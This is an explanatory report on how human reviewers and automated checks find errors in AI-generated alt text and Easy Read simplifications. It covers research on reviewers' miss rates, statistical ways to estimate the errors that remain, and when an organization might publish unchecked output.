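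A checker can also use fixed rules instead of a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) used such rules to compare numbers, negations and dates in clinical summaries with the patients' records. On 3,786 claims, the rules reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. A rule that compares 200 with 400 doesn't rely on what the usual dose is, so it won't fill in the same wrong number as the model that wrote the text.

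These rules test only the claims in the summary, so they would pass the benefits letter. Similar rules could instead list every number, date and "if" in the original that has no match in the simplification. They would flag the missing "28 days" and the 12 in "regulation 12", and a person could quickly see which mattered.

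## How human reviewers should work, and what they still miss

No single person can check everything about an AI description or simplification. The people who can compare it with its source are usually not the people who will rely on it. A proper review needs both groups, and the order in which they work affects what they find.

### Reviewing an image description

The first reviewer must be able to see the image, and should also see the page it will appear on. Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, found that good alt text depends on context that can be hard for anyone but the document's author to know. A reviewer who isn't the author should ask what the image is for.

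Suppose a pharmacy's website shows the painkiller box from the earlier example to help customers choose a medicine. Before reading the AI's description, the sighted reviewer looks at the picture and writes down what a customer would need, such as the strength, the number of tablets and any warnings. They then compare each claim in the description with the picture and correct the strength from 200 mg to 400 mg. Finally, they check their notes for anything the description left out.

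A blind reviewer then listens to the corrected description with a screen reader, along with the rest of the page. Nobody should tell them beforehand what the picture shows, because they might use that knowledge to fill gaps in the description. They can judge whether it is confusing, too long or a repeat of the text around it. They can also ask questions, such as whether there is anyone who shouldn't take these tablets. If the sighted reviewer forgot the ulcer warning, they will have to look at the picture again to answer.

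If the blind reviewer went first, they might spend time improving the wording of a false description. The sighted reviewer also has to check any changes the blind reviewer asks for, since new details could be wrong too.

A publisher may be able to afford this for its important images, but it doesn't help someone who photographs a tin at home and wants an answer in a few seconds.

### Reviewing a simplification

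Reviewers can't judge whether a simplification leaves out too much until someone has decided what the reader needs. e-include's *how a text is made*, a guide to commissioning Easy Read, makes this decision the first step and gives it to a person with authority over the content, so a translator can't decide alone that a legal condition is unnecessary.

For the benefits letter, that person could be a benefits officer. The officer lists the facts in the original that claimants need, compares the list with the AI's version, and puts back the missing exception for people in hospital. A language editor then simplifies the new sentence to "If you are in hospital on 14 March, you have 28 more days." This is clear but wrong, because the 28 days start when the person leaves hospital. So the officer needs to compare the edited version with the original again.

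People with intellectual disabilities test the letter last, by explaining what they would do if they received it. One of them might say that they have a blood test at the hospital on 14 March, so they can send the form later. It is unclear from the original letter whether a short visit counts, so the officer has to find out. The officer makes the comparison before this test so that the readers don't test a letter that is about to change.

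| Reviewer | Can find | Can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted reviewer | Wrong, invented or missing details in a description | Whether it makes sense to someone who only hears it |
| Blind reviewer | Confusing wording, unanswered questions | A believable false detail |
| Subject expert | A changed rule, a lost exception, a wrong explanation | Words that are hard for the intended reader |
| Language editor | Long sentences, unexplained terms, poor order | An error that takes expert knowledge to recognise |
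| Intended reader of a simplification | Words and instructions they can't follow | A wrong date or a missing exception |

A German health publisher uses a different order, which Ballwieser, Hörner and colleagues describe in *AI-Assisted Plain Language Translation in Health Communication*. An editor revises the AI's text, and a medical expert then checks it. With the better of the two AI models they tested, editing took an average of 1 hour 32 minutes per text and the expert's check took 21 minutes. An organization that can arrange only one expert check should probably do it after the editing, since an earlier check can't catch the editor's mistakes. The expert still needs the original, because a medically correct text can leave out something important.

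The publisher's error counts show why the editor can't replace the expert. In tests on 12 health texts, editors caught about 50 content errors in the weaker model's output, and about 10 more needed the expert. For the better model, the figures were about 20 and 11. The better model made far fewer errors that an editor could handle alone, but about as many that needed the expert.

The expert review caught errors such as "tumor in the belly" in a list of causes of night sweats. The original said "insulinoma", a rare insulin-producing tumour of the pancreas. The simpler phrase follows the rules of plain language, so an editor has no obvious reason to object to it. Ballwieser and colleagues don't say how many errors got past both the editor and the expert.

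### How three disability organizations check their texts

The most detailed account of this work is *Beyond Readability Metrics* (Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, 2026), a study of three disability advocacy organizations in the United States. The researchers held group discussions with 11 practitioners who produce plain-language material for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. All three organizations put accuracy first.

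One of them, which the study calls Organization B, explains bills and ballot measures to disabled people in more than a dozen states. Its work has six stages:

1. Staff look through new bills in each state.
2. A colleague reviews which of them are relevant.
3. Staff create a document with links to the source.
4. Software tools help to produce a first draft.
5. Staff use their knowledge of policy to simplify the text.
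6. Two analysts review the result, combining expertise in policy and accessibility.

Staff also copy the original text below the simplified version so anyone can compare them. None of the six stages is a test with intended readers. All three organizations did get feedback from their communities, and Organization C writes its material together with people with disabilities. But a reader can find a summary helpful without knowing that it left out a condition.

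Five of the practitioners then reviewed GPT-4o's simplifications of 12 documents that their organizations had already simplified. The model's instructions were based on guidelines from disabled people's organizations. The practitioners thought aloud as they read, and two researchers sorted their concerns into four types.

| Concern | Documents |
|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Accuracy problems | 5 of 12 (42%) |
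| Unsuitable structure | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Lost information | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The practitioners identified 54 technical terms that needed an explanation, and the AI had explained none of them. Knowing which terms to explain took experience with the readers. For example, Organization A's material defines "state plan" and "federal appropriation", even though the words in them are fairly ordinary.

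The worst accuracy problem that Kumar and colleagues describe was in a text about second-degree murder. The original defined it as an unlawful killing by a dangerous act that showed a "depraved mind". The AI changed this to "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more". This reads easily, and someone who didn't know the law could well believe it. The words "and more" were also a problem for Organization B, which wants every item in a list written out and explained.

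Twelve documents are too few for a reliable error rate, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The practitioners also knew that an AI had written the texts, which may have made them stricter. But each organization's session lasted only 30 to 45 minutes and covered three to five documents. That is hardly enough time to compare a policy document with its source line by line, so the practitioners may have missed some errors. Lost information is the problem they most likely undercounted, because it is the hardest to notice without a full comparison.

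Organization B had tried generative AI for its policy texts but gave it up because checking the output took more effort than the AI saved. This makes sense for legal material, since a policy analyst has to read the bill closely whether they write the summary or check one written by AI, and checking also means looking for mistakes in the AI's wording. The organization was happier using AI to describe academic posters that came without a description. One analyst said it provided a good structure and saved time.

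Practitioners in the other organizations kept using AI for first drafts, though one said that some documents had taken five or six attempts. That person checked "if the information is all there" and then looked for odd errors, such as a change in an organization's name. Kumar and colleagues recommend that software mark every change and point out where the AI has shortened a list. An analyst could then approve or reject each cut without having to find it first.

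### Rules for sending a text to an expert

An organization with thousands of texts may want experts to see only the risky ones. Moreno and Martínez propose rules for choosing them, based on automatic scores. The first rule sends a text to an expert if its readability score is above 80 and its similarity in meaning to the original is below 0.85. This should catch texts that were made easier by changing their meaning. The second applies if the AI has deleted a lot (a deletion score above 0.40) and the factual consistency score is below 0.80. The third is for texts with poor structure.

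The second rule is meant to catch missing essentials, but it sends a text to an expert only if both of its conditions are true. The AI's benefits letter left out the hospital exception and said nothing that contradicted the original. A consistency score that mainly measures whether the original supports the new text could therefore be high, and this rule would then not send the letter to an expert.

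The experts' checklist has a similar weakness. It covers six areas, including common words, short sentences and keeping the essentials, and a text complies if it satisfies at least two thirds of them. A simplified letter could leave out the original's most important exception, fail only one area, and still comply. A sensible expert would reject it anyway, but the checklist doesn't require it. An organization that adopts the checklist should make a missing essential fact an automatic failure.

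Moreno and Martínez add stronger safeguards. Software may never approve a text by itself in high-risk areas, such as medicine doses or legal warnings, and experts review a sample of the texts it approves in other areas. For a benefits letter, the ban on automatic approval would probably protect claimants better than any of the score rules.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these rules find the texts that most need an expert. The thresholds are illustrations, and Moreno and Martínez leave broader validation to future work. They show the process on one Spanish sentence about hunting licences, in which the AI replaced *trámites* (administrative procedures) with the colloquial *papeleos* (paperwork) and the expert review restored the more precise term. The correction is reasonable, but one example that the researchers chose themselves can't show how many bad texts the rules would let through.

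The same group later used similar rules in a competition for Spanish Easy Read, which Moreno, Martínez and colleagues (2026) describe in *HULAT2 at MER-TRANS 2026*. The rules helped direct a system of several AI models, and its best version scored 44.1 on the word-overlap measure SARI, compared with 38.5 for a simpler system. But the process was fully automatic, with no expert review, and a higher overlap score is weak evidence of fidelity.

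### How much time editors save

Other editors have had a different experience from Organization B's. In *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German*, Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues (2026) had editors correct simplifications by GPT-4o and by capito.ai, a commercial system. The editors were about 30% more productive than when they simplified texts entirely by hand. If productivity means texts per hour, each text took about 23% less time.

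The study, which the researchers presented at the language-resources conference LREC, also involved Easy Language experts and readers with and without cognitive impairments, according to *Two papers on text simplification accepted at LREC 2026* (2026), a short post by one of the researchers. The experts rated the texts favourably, but only GPT-4o's simplifications improved readers' comprehension. The groups also differed substantially in how they perceived and understood the texts. Expert approval therefore can't replace testing with readers, even for judging whether a text is easy.

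Ballwieser and colleagues report a much larger saving of up to two thirds. They compared their process with manual translation by outside companies, so some of the saving may come from doing the work in-house. Carrer and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of the effect of the AI draft itself.

Neither figure shows how many errors remained after editing, so an editor who skims the AI's text and approves it will look very productive. *Making Jobs Accessible through AI-supported Easy Language Translation* (Merkel, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a German project that is studying how readable and understandable AI-generated and edited Easy Language texts are. The project should help show what readers gain from the time editors spend.

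### False statements that reviewers pass

Reviewers with medical training also miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. A mix of medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers first went through each answer section by section and marked errors. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same answers.

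The researchers selected 834 sections for a second review. In 402 of them, the first-pass annotators had disagreed, and in another 389 only GPT-5 had reported an error. Most of the remaining 43 came from questions that the researchers had designed to produce a false answer, but where nobody had found one. Medical experts then decided whether each section contained an error.

The researchers compared each expert's decision with those of the first-pass annotators. In 70% of these comparisons, the annotator had passed the section and the expert judged it wrong. The opposite happened in less than 3%.

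The 70% comes from sections the researchers chose because something suggested a mistake. They left out the many sections that everyone had passed, so the figure doesn't mean that reviewers miss 70% of errors, or that 70% of what they approve is wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 940 statements, of which 30 are wrong. A second checker disputes 40 of the 940, and an expert confirms that these include the 30 wrong ones. The reviewer was wrong about 75% of the disputed statements, but only about 3% of all the statements they approved were wrong.

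Cecil and Freedman also calculated what share of the known errors a single annotator had found. They added back the sections on which all the annotators had agreed, which brought the total to 1,730 sections. An individual annotator had caught about 21% of the errors when medical experts made the final decision, and 20% when professional fact-checkers did.

These figures could be too high, because they don't count errors that nobody suspected. They could also be too low, because the experts counted some faults that weren't part of the annotators' task, such as false references and missing information. The experts also read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before making their final decisions, and may have been persuaded by comments that were wrong.

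The experts were also an imperfect standard. When two of them judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. That is barely more than would be expected by chance, because the experts found errors in nearly everything they saw. In 12% of their judgments, they said they needed to do more research before deciding.

A similar check on MedExpert, another collection of medical answers, suggests that the problem isn't limited to these annotators. Cecil and Freedman took sections that the original annotators had passed but GPT-5 had flagged, and experts found an error in 78% of them. This figure again covers only disputed sections, and some of the errors were trivial or outside the original annotators' task. One error that could have caused harm was a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test during pregnancy.

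The annotators in both collections had no original text for comparison, so their results don't transfer directly to simplified letters. A reviewer who has the original letter should find a missing date more easily. The results are more relevant to explanations an AI added, because reviewers can't confirm those from the original.

Annotators rated each answer's overall accuracy and also marked its sections. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible overall rating contained at least one section with an error. This finding applies to almost any review. A reviewer who reads a whole letter and then judges its accuracy is likely to make the same mistake, so it is safer to record a decision for each claim.

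A second reviewer can help if they work separately and see the first reviewer's comments only after making their own decisions. Software can be one of the reviewers. By the experts' standard, GPT-5 found 71% of the known errors. This figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-5's own suggestions helped determine which sections the experts saw, but new runs without that influence still found far more errors than a single annotator did. GPT-5 was not good enough to work alone, because in 173 of the 834 sections it passed something that an expert judged wrong.

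### Whether an AI draft makes authors less careful

In a study by Mack and colleagues, 12 sighted people wrote significantly worse alt text for images from PowerPoint slides when they started from an automatic draft than when they started from an empty box. The average quality, on a scale up to 4, was 2.38 with a draft and 2.96 without, according to a11y-paradise's summary of the study, *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*. This matters because many organizations would like the author of a page to correct an AI's draft, which seems safer than publishing the draft unedited and quicker than starting from nothing.

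The sighted authors in the study tended to treat the draft description as a "gold standard" and often made only small changes to it. More than half rated inaccurate automatic descriptions as acceptable, while all six screen-reader users found the same descriptions unacceptable. Sighted authors may therefore need a blind colleague to tell them what standard descriptions should meet, as well as whether a particular description meets it.

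The drafts came from a 2021 captioning system, and systems of that time might describe the Taj Mahal only as a building. An author who adds a few words to a poor caption will still have a poor description, but today's drafts are much better. In a recent example, experts rated the university disability staff's alt text more accurate when the staff worked with AI. The staff were describing research figures outside their own field, so the AI probably supplied knowledge they lacked. But a higher average rating doesn't show whether they noticed the AI's errors.

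In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) tested drafts of different quality. Their 30 participants were beginners at audio description, which is spoken narration of what happens in a video. Each participant wrote some descriptions from scratch, edited some drafts from an AI given only a simple instruction, and edited others from an AI given professional guidelines and information about the video.

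The better drafts saved participants time and effort, while the worse ones led them to delete and rewrite more. Participants also added missing information and adjusted the timing. But the existing wording could steer their edits, and they didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies. This is a problem for publishers who expect better AI to make review easier, because an editor who would rewrite a bad draft may change only a few words in a good one and leave a wrong number in place.

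Nobody seems to have given alt-text authors good modern drafts with known errors and counted how many they correct, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It seems sensible for reviewers to look at the image or read the original before they open the AI's version, as in the procedures above, so that they have their own idea of what it should contain. Mack and colleagues found some support for a similar approach, in that authors wrote better alt text when the software suggested what to include, such as the main action in a photo or the main point of a chart. These prompts direct authors' attention to the picture, which is easy to neglect when there is a finished draft to read.

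## How much to review, and how to estimate the errors that remain

Reviewers miss some errors, so an organization that has checked all its AI descriptions still doesn't know how many are wrong. It can estimate the number with simple arithmetic, but the estimate is often too low because an error that one reviewer misses tends to be hard for the next reviewer to catch too.

### What a second reviewer adds

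Suppose a city council's website has 10,000 AI image descriptions, and 800 of them (8%) are faulty. All figures for the council are illustrative.

One reviewer checks every description, and catches and corrects 70% of the faulty ones. The other 30% remain, which is 240 descriptions, or 2.4% of the total. If a second reviewer catches 70% of those 240, 72 remain (0.72%). In general, if e is the original error rate, r₁ the share of errors that the first reviewer catches, and r₂ the share of the remaining errors that the second catches, the final error rate is

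e × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

Two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. Errors that the first reviewer missed are usually harder than average for the second to catch, so the second can expect to catch less than 70% of them. If the second reviewer catches only 40%, 144 faulty descriptions remain (1.44%), twice as many as if the mistakes were independent.

| Review | Faulty descriptions left | Error rate | Descriptions the last reviewer reads per error caught |
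|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8% | – |
| One reviewer | 240 | 2.4% | 18 |
| Two, independent | 72 | 0.72% | 60 |
| Two, with shared blind spots | 144 | 1.44% | 104 |

At two minutes per description, each full check takes about 333 hours. The first reviewer catches an error every 36 minutes on average. An independent second reviewer catches one every two hours, and a second reviewer who shares the first's blind spots catches one every three and a half hours.

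Reviewers can share blind spots. Suppose 120 of the 800 faulty descriptions leave out a warning or condition that neither reviewer thinks to look for. The first reviewer catches 560 of the other 680, which leaves 120 ordinary errors and all 120 omissions. The second reviewer, who is about as good as the first, catches 80% of the ordinary errors (96) but none of the omissions, so only 40% of the remaining errors are caught. A third reviewer of the same kind would catch about 19 more ordinary errors, but the omissions would remain however many such reviewers the council hired. Someone who looked only for missing information and caught 70% of the omissions would remove 84 errors.

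Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar pattern among AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, along with two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The systems could not compare the papers with the originals, so someone who can see the image has a better chance of noticing what a description leaves out. Still, the test suggests that combining different reviewers helps a lot with most errors but much less with omissions.

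### Estimating the total from two reviewers

In reality, the council wouldn't know that 800 of its descriptions were faulty. To estimate the number, it first has to decide what counts as faulty, and that decision can change the estimate greatly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, studied medical notes that commercial AI products had written from consultations. They gave an AI reviewer the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. When told to reject every suspected error that it could defensibly reject, the reviewer confirmed 9.3% of them. Under a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0%. Human reviewers may not vary that much, but a council could easily halve its measured error rate by deciding that missing details don't count. It should write down its definition, with examples, before counting starts.

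Suppose the council then picks 1,000 of the original descriptions at random, and two reviewers check them separately. One finds 60 errors and the other finds 50. 40 errors appear on both lists, so together they found 70 different errors (60 + 50 − 40).

The overlap shows roughly how good each reviewer is. Of the 50 errors the second reviewer found, the first had also found 40, or 80%. If the first reviewer catches 80% of all errors, then their 60 must be 80% of the total, which makes the total 75. With a and b for the number of errors each reviewer found and c for the number in common, the formula is

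total errors ≈ a × b / c = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The reviewers have found 70 errors, so about five remain. Plus Magazine's *Independence Day* (2003) estimates the number of errors that both reviewers missed as (a − c)(b − c)/c, which also gives five (20 × 10 / 40). If the sample is typical, about 750 of the council's 10,000 descriptions are faulty.

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this method for proofreaders in 1975. Biologists use the same formula to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that with two independent readers, the estimate becomes increasingly likely to fall within any given percentage of the true number as the number of errors grows. With figures as small as the council's, chance alone could easily move the estimate up or down by about six errors.

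A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for both reviewers to notice. Suppose the 1,000 descriptions contain 80 errors, and five of these are omitted warnings that neither reviewer would notice. Even if the formula correctly estimates the other 75, it leaves out these five, so the council would expect five errors to remain when there were actually ten.

The estimate can be too low even if every error can be found. When some errors are easier to find than others, both reviewers mostly find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. This makes c larger and the estimate smaller. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a technical page from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that digitizes books, warns of the same underestimate.

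Briand, El Emam and colleagues measured the error in such estimates in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Software professionals at NASA had searched requirements documents for defects, and the researchers knew how many defects each document contained. They formed every group of two or more inspectors and tried several versions of the method on each group's findings. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find typically came within 5–16% of the true number.

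Few councils will pay four people to check the same image descriptions. With two reviewers who work in the same way, it is safest to treat the estimate of remaining errors as a minimum.

The estimate can also be much too high if the reviewers look for different things. Suppose one concentrates on wrong numbers and the other on missing information, and they find 60 and 50 errors with only 10 in common. The formula then gives 300, although the true number may be far lower. Pairs of reviewers who catch the most errors between them can therefore produce the least accurate estimates. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since two people seldom make the same one, so someone has to settle the disputed cases before the council uses the formula.

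### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the council has finished its corrections and wants to know whether they worked. It picks 300 descriptions at random from the full 10,000, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with any of them. If 1% of the descriptions were faulty, the chance of picking 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The council can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

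For other sample sizes, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that a surgeon who has had no complications may not have done enough operations to see one. The council's limit of 1% still allows for as many as 100 faulty descriptions in 10,000.

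The rule also assumes that the reviewer would notice every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.4% (1% ÷ 0.7), and the council would need about 430 clean descriptions to bring it back to 1%. If the reviewer never notices a certain kind of error, reviewing more descriptions cannot show that it is rare.

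This matters most after a review, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers missed. In the example with shared blind spots, 144 faulty descriptions remain, and 120 of them have omissions that neither reviewer looks for. If a similar reviewer checks a random 300 descriptions, there is about a 56% chance that they find no errors, which would lead the council to conclude that its error rate was below 1% when it was really 1.44%. A reviewer who missed nothing would find at least one error in about 99% of such samples.

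A sample of 300 is small enough to check much more carefully than the full set. The council could ask two people with different expertise to check it, and give them several times as long for each image.

### Review by risk, with a random sample alongside

These calculations give equal weight to an error in the description of a park bench and one in the description of a vaccination leaflet, but the second is much more likely to hurt someone. Suppose 1,500 of the council's images are high-risk because they show medicines, deadlines, legal rights or amounts of money, and the council can review only 1,500 descriptions. If the error rate is 8% everywhere and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, they will catch about 84 whichever 1,500 descriptions they check. If they check a random selection, only about 13 of those errors will be in high-risk descriptions, compared with all 84 if they check the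 high-risk group.

US health regulations take a similar approach to machine translation for people with limited English. They require a qualified human translator to review the translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex or technical language (eCFR, the online federal regulations). The rule doesn't cover image descriptions or Easy Read, but a mistake in a benefits letter can do the same harm whether it comes from translation or simplification.

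If the council reviews only the high-risk descriptions, it learns nothing about the other 8,500. It can't apply the high-risk error rate to them, because the tests on product photos suggest that reading small print on a medicine box is much harder for an AI model than recognising a park bench. The council also needs to check a random sample of the rest. If it checks 300 and finds 17 errors, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the estimated true rate is about 8%, or roughly 690 faulty descriptions. Chance variation in the sample alone means the number could be anywhere from about 370 to 1,000.

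A random sample can also reveal mistakes in how the council assessed risk. For example, someone might class a photo of a library as low-risk without noticing a sign in the window with the closing date for a grant. Software that sorts images by their AI descriptions would make this worse. If the AI leaves out the sign, the description contains no date, so the omission that a reviewer needs to find also causes the software to class the image as low-risk. The council should sort by the image and its page instead.

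W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0*, a procedure for checking whether websites and apps are accessible, also combines the two kinds of selection. Evaluators first choose a structured sample that covers the site's common pages, essential functions and types of content. They then add random pages equal to 10% of that sample, so 80 chosen pages would need another eight. If the random pages contain a new type of content or problem, the evaluators have to choose more pages.

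A random sample is a sensible way to find gaps in the structured sample, but eight items are far too few to estimate an error rate. If 8% of the council's descriptions were faulty, a random sample of eight would contain no faulty ones about half the time.

For simplified texts, Moreno and Martínez suggest that the experts' sample cover 5–10% of outputs, and that human review be mandatory after any change of model or policy. A percentage is less useful for a small organization, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of items in the sample. If an office with 200 letters checked 5% of them and found all ten correct, about a quarter of the 200 could still be faulty. A service with a million outputs would have to check 50,000, far more than it needs for a good estimate of the overall error rate.

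### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

All these estimates depend on what share of errors the reviewer catches, which the council can measure by planting some. It could take 50 correct descriptions, put a known error into each, and mix them into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer catches 35 of the 50, their catch rate is about 70%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could be from about 56% to 81%. If the same reviewer finds 56 real errors in 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions, the estimated total is 80 (56 ÷ 0.7), so about 24 remain.

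Briand and colleagues trace this method in software testing to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills. They also cite the main objection, that planted errors tend to be much easier to find than natural ones. Suppose the council's reviewer catches 90% of the planted errors but only 70% of the real ones. The council would estimate 62 real errors instead of 80, and think six remained when there were 24.

The first errors Litvak put in his test were so basic that the AI systems found nearly all of them, so he had to make it harder by deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. For the council, that would mean removing a warning from some descriptions and changing a digit in others, rather than just adding obvious errors such as an elephant in the park.

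The mix of planted errors also affects the result. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong numbers but only 20% of omissions would catch about 38 of 50 planted errors if 40 were wrong numbers and 10 were omissions, but only about 17 if 10 were wrong numbers and 40 were omissions. Nobody knows the right mix until they know which errors the AI makes, so it is better to report a separate catch rate for each kind. *To Err Is Human* (2025) does this for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes overall, with rates ranging from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mistakes in formulas. The researchers concluded that the system's count of real mistakes was probably too low.

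Real AI errors that somebody caught later, for example after a complaint from a blind resident, would make more realistic tests than invented ones, though they leave out any error that nobody has noticed. The council should also mix in some descriptions that it knows are correct, to measure false alarms. It needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that the ones the reviewer misses don't end up on the website.

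## When to publish, and what to tell readers

Organizations can't review every AI output or catch every error, so they have to decide which outputs to publish anyway and what to tell the people who will rely on them.

### Whether an unchecked version is better than none

Without AI, most images and texts stay inaccessible. Freyer, Kempt and Klöser (2024), in *Easy-read and large language models*, point out that Easy Read requires trained writers, so public bodies mostly use it only for essential administrative information. Someone who needs it may get a letter about their benefits but no film reviews or local news. Freyer and colleagues argue that AI could let these readers depend less on other people and take more part in public debate, and they see this as a matter of justice.

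AI can also answer questions, which a printed Easy Read leaflet can't. Rodgers, in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*, gives the example of someone who reads a benefits guide, asks what "means-tested" means, and then asks for an example. The reader can ask in private and as often as they like. This is a real advantage, even though Rodgers is director of disability policy at Microsoft, which sells the AI tool she recommends.

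Many blind people also value the privacy of asking a machine, but this depends on what the tool does with their images. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users in the United States for the American Foundation for the Blind. For sensitive information, 60% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions would rather use an AI tool than a human reader if the tool didn't save or share images, but only 16% would if it shared them with a tech company. The survey can't show what Easy Read readers want, because only nine of the 1,735 participants had an intellectual disability.

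The same survey supports the main argument against unchecked outputs, that they contain errors readers can't see. Roughly one in five of the disabled respondents who used AI image descriptions (91 people) reported a mistake that had hurt them or made their lives harder. One used AI to help with tax forms and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a person. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day. That mistake was obvious, but an instruction to apply the medication four times a day instead of twice would not have been.

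Disabled users were also more likely than nondisabled users to rate image descriptions as "mostly accurate" (56.3% against 46.4%), but less likely to rate AI captions of speech that way (50.5% against 58.5%). Silverman and colleagues think disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. This is plausible, but the two groups may also use the tools for different things, and many of the disabled participants could see.

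Some disability organizations worry that AI will lower the standard even when its outputs are accurate. The American Foundation for the Blind accepts that a vague description is better than silence for someone browsing a website, but calls "better than nothing" a dangerously low bar. It warns of "automated inclusion", in which a company uses AI to look accessible without paying for the human work. Such a company may stop writing descriptions by hand and give users no way to report a bad one.

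The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US group run by and for autistic adults, takes the strictest position and opposes any use of generative AI for plain language. Its July 2025 newsletter, *ASAN July Update*, summarizes its statement on the issue. The group had asked AI programs to write in plain language and found big mistakes. It also argues that plain language works because disabled people take part in writing it.

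Better models would weaken the first of these arguments but not the second. Gross, in *Learning How to Write in Plain Language from Self-advocates*, describes how the group pays people with intellectual disabilities to edit its texts. In 2019, ten of these editors edited an Easy Read guide to voting. In the sentence "Special machines are set up at the polling places", they changed "Special machines" to "Counting machines" because "special" reminded them of "special needs". A picture of a shield, meant to illustrate "protect", made them think of the police. A reviewer who only compared the guide with its source would have found neither problem.

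Editors like these could also improve an AI draft, so their work is a stronger reason to involve them before publishing than to reject AI drafts altogether. The group's fear is still reasonable, because an organization that gets a fluent draft for free may decide it no longer needs to pay the editors.

### Low stakes and high stakes

A simple calculation shows why the right decision depends on the content. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the share of the wrong ones that readers notice. A correct output does the reader an amount of good B, and a wrong output that they believe does an amount of harm H. If the reader would otherwise get nothing, publishing without review does more good than harm on average when

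(1 − e) × B > e × (1 − d) × H

Suppose 8% of descriptions are wrong and readers notice half of the errors. Publishing is worthwhile if an error that readers believe does less than 23 times as much harm as a correct description does good (0.92 ÷ 0.04). If readers notice none of the errors, as when a simplified letter leaves out an exception, the limit falls to 11.5 times. The harm from a wrong tent colour in a photo of a village fair is far below either limit, but the harm from a wrong dose could easily exceed both.

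These figures are illustrative, and the formula ignores the time and trust that people lose on errors they do notice. It also assumes that readers would otherwise get no information, which is often untrue for important content. Someone who can't understand a benefits letter may phone the office and get the right answer. If a clear but wrong simplification stops them from phoning, it leaves them worse off than the difficult original would.

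The arguments on both sides look quite different for a council's photos of a fair and for its benefits letters.

| Argument | 200 photos of a village fair | A letter about housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Readers would otherwise get nothing | Strong, since nobody is likely to describe them all by hand | Weak, since the council can phone the reader or have the letter reviewed |
| Speed | Helpful while people are talking about the fair | A day's delay for review matters little if the reader has weeks to reply |
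| Privacy | Irrelevant, because the photos are public | Weak, because the council already knows what the letter says |
| Hidden errors | Usually harmless | Can cost someone their rent money |
| A lower standard for disabled people | A real fault, but smaller than having no descriptions | Serious, because other residents get a letter that somebody checked |

Privacy is a good reason for a blind person to read their own post with an app, but not for the council to skip its review.

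Freyer and colleagues point out that a support worker who explains a letter to someone may also notice that it is a scam. An AI could instead make a fraudulent demand for money more convincing by rewriting it in short, clear sentences. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that the support worker's protection is paternalistic, and some readers would gladly give it up for more independence. They recommend that AI support existing care rather than replace it, and that developers build tools for specific purposes, such as government letters. They think public access to Easy Read AI would be morally required, but only once developers have reliably solved the technical problems.

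People can already paste a letter into a chatbot, so that condition no longer keeps unreliable simplifications away from them, but it is still a good test for what an organization publishes under its own name. For low-stakes images, publishing at once and checking a random sample seems sensible. For medicines, money, deadlines and legal rights, the organization should hold the AI's version until someone has reviewed it, and offer a phone number or a meeting in the meantime. Sometimes it can avoid using AI. For example, a pharmacy already knows the strength and warnings of the tablets it sells, so it can put them on the page as text instead of using a model to read them from a photo.

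### Whether wording can make readers more careful

If an unchecked description must be published, its wording might at least encourage the right amount of doubt. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) studied this in two stages.

Researchers first observed six blind people reading 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. They told the participants that an algorithm had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident it was. Participants tended to believe the captions anyway. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they invented a connection between the two.

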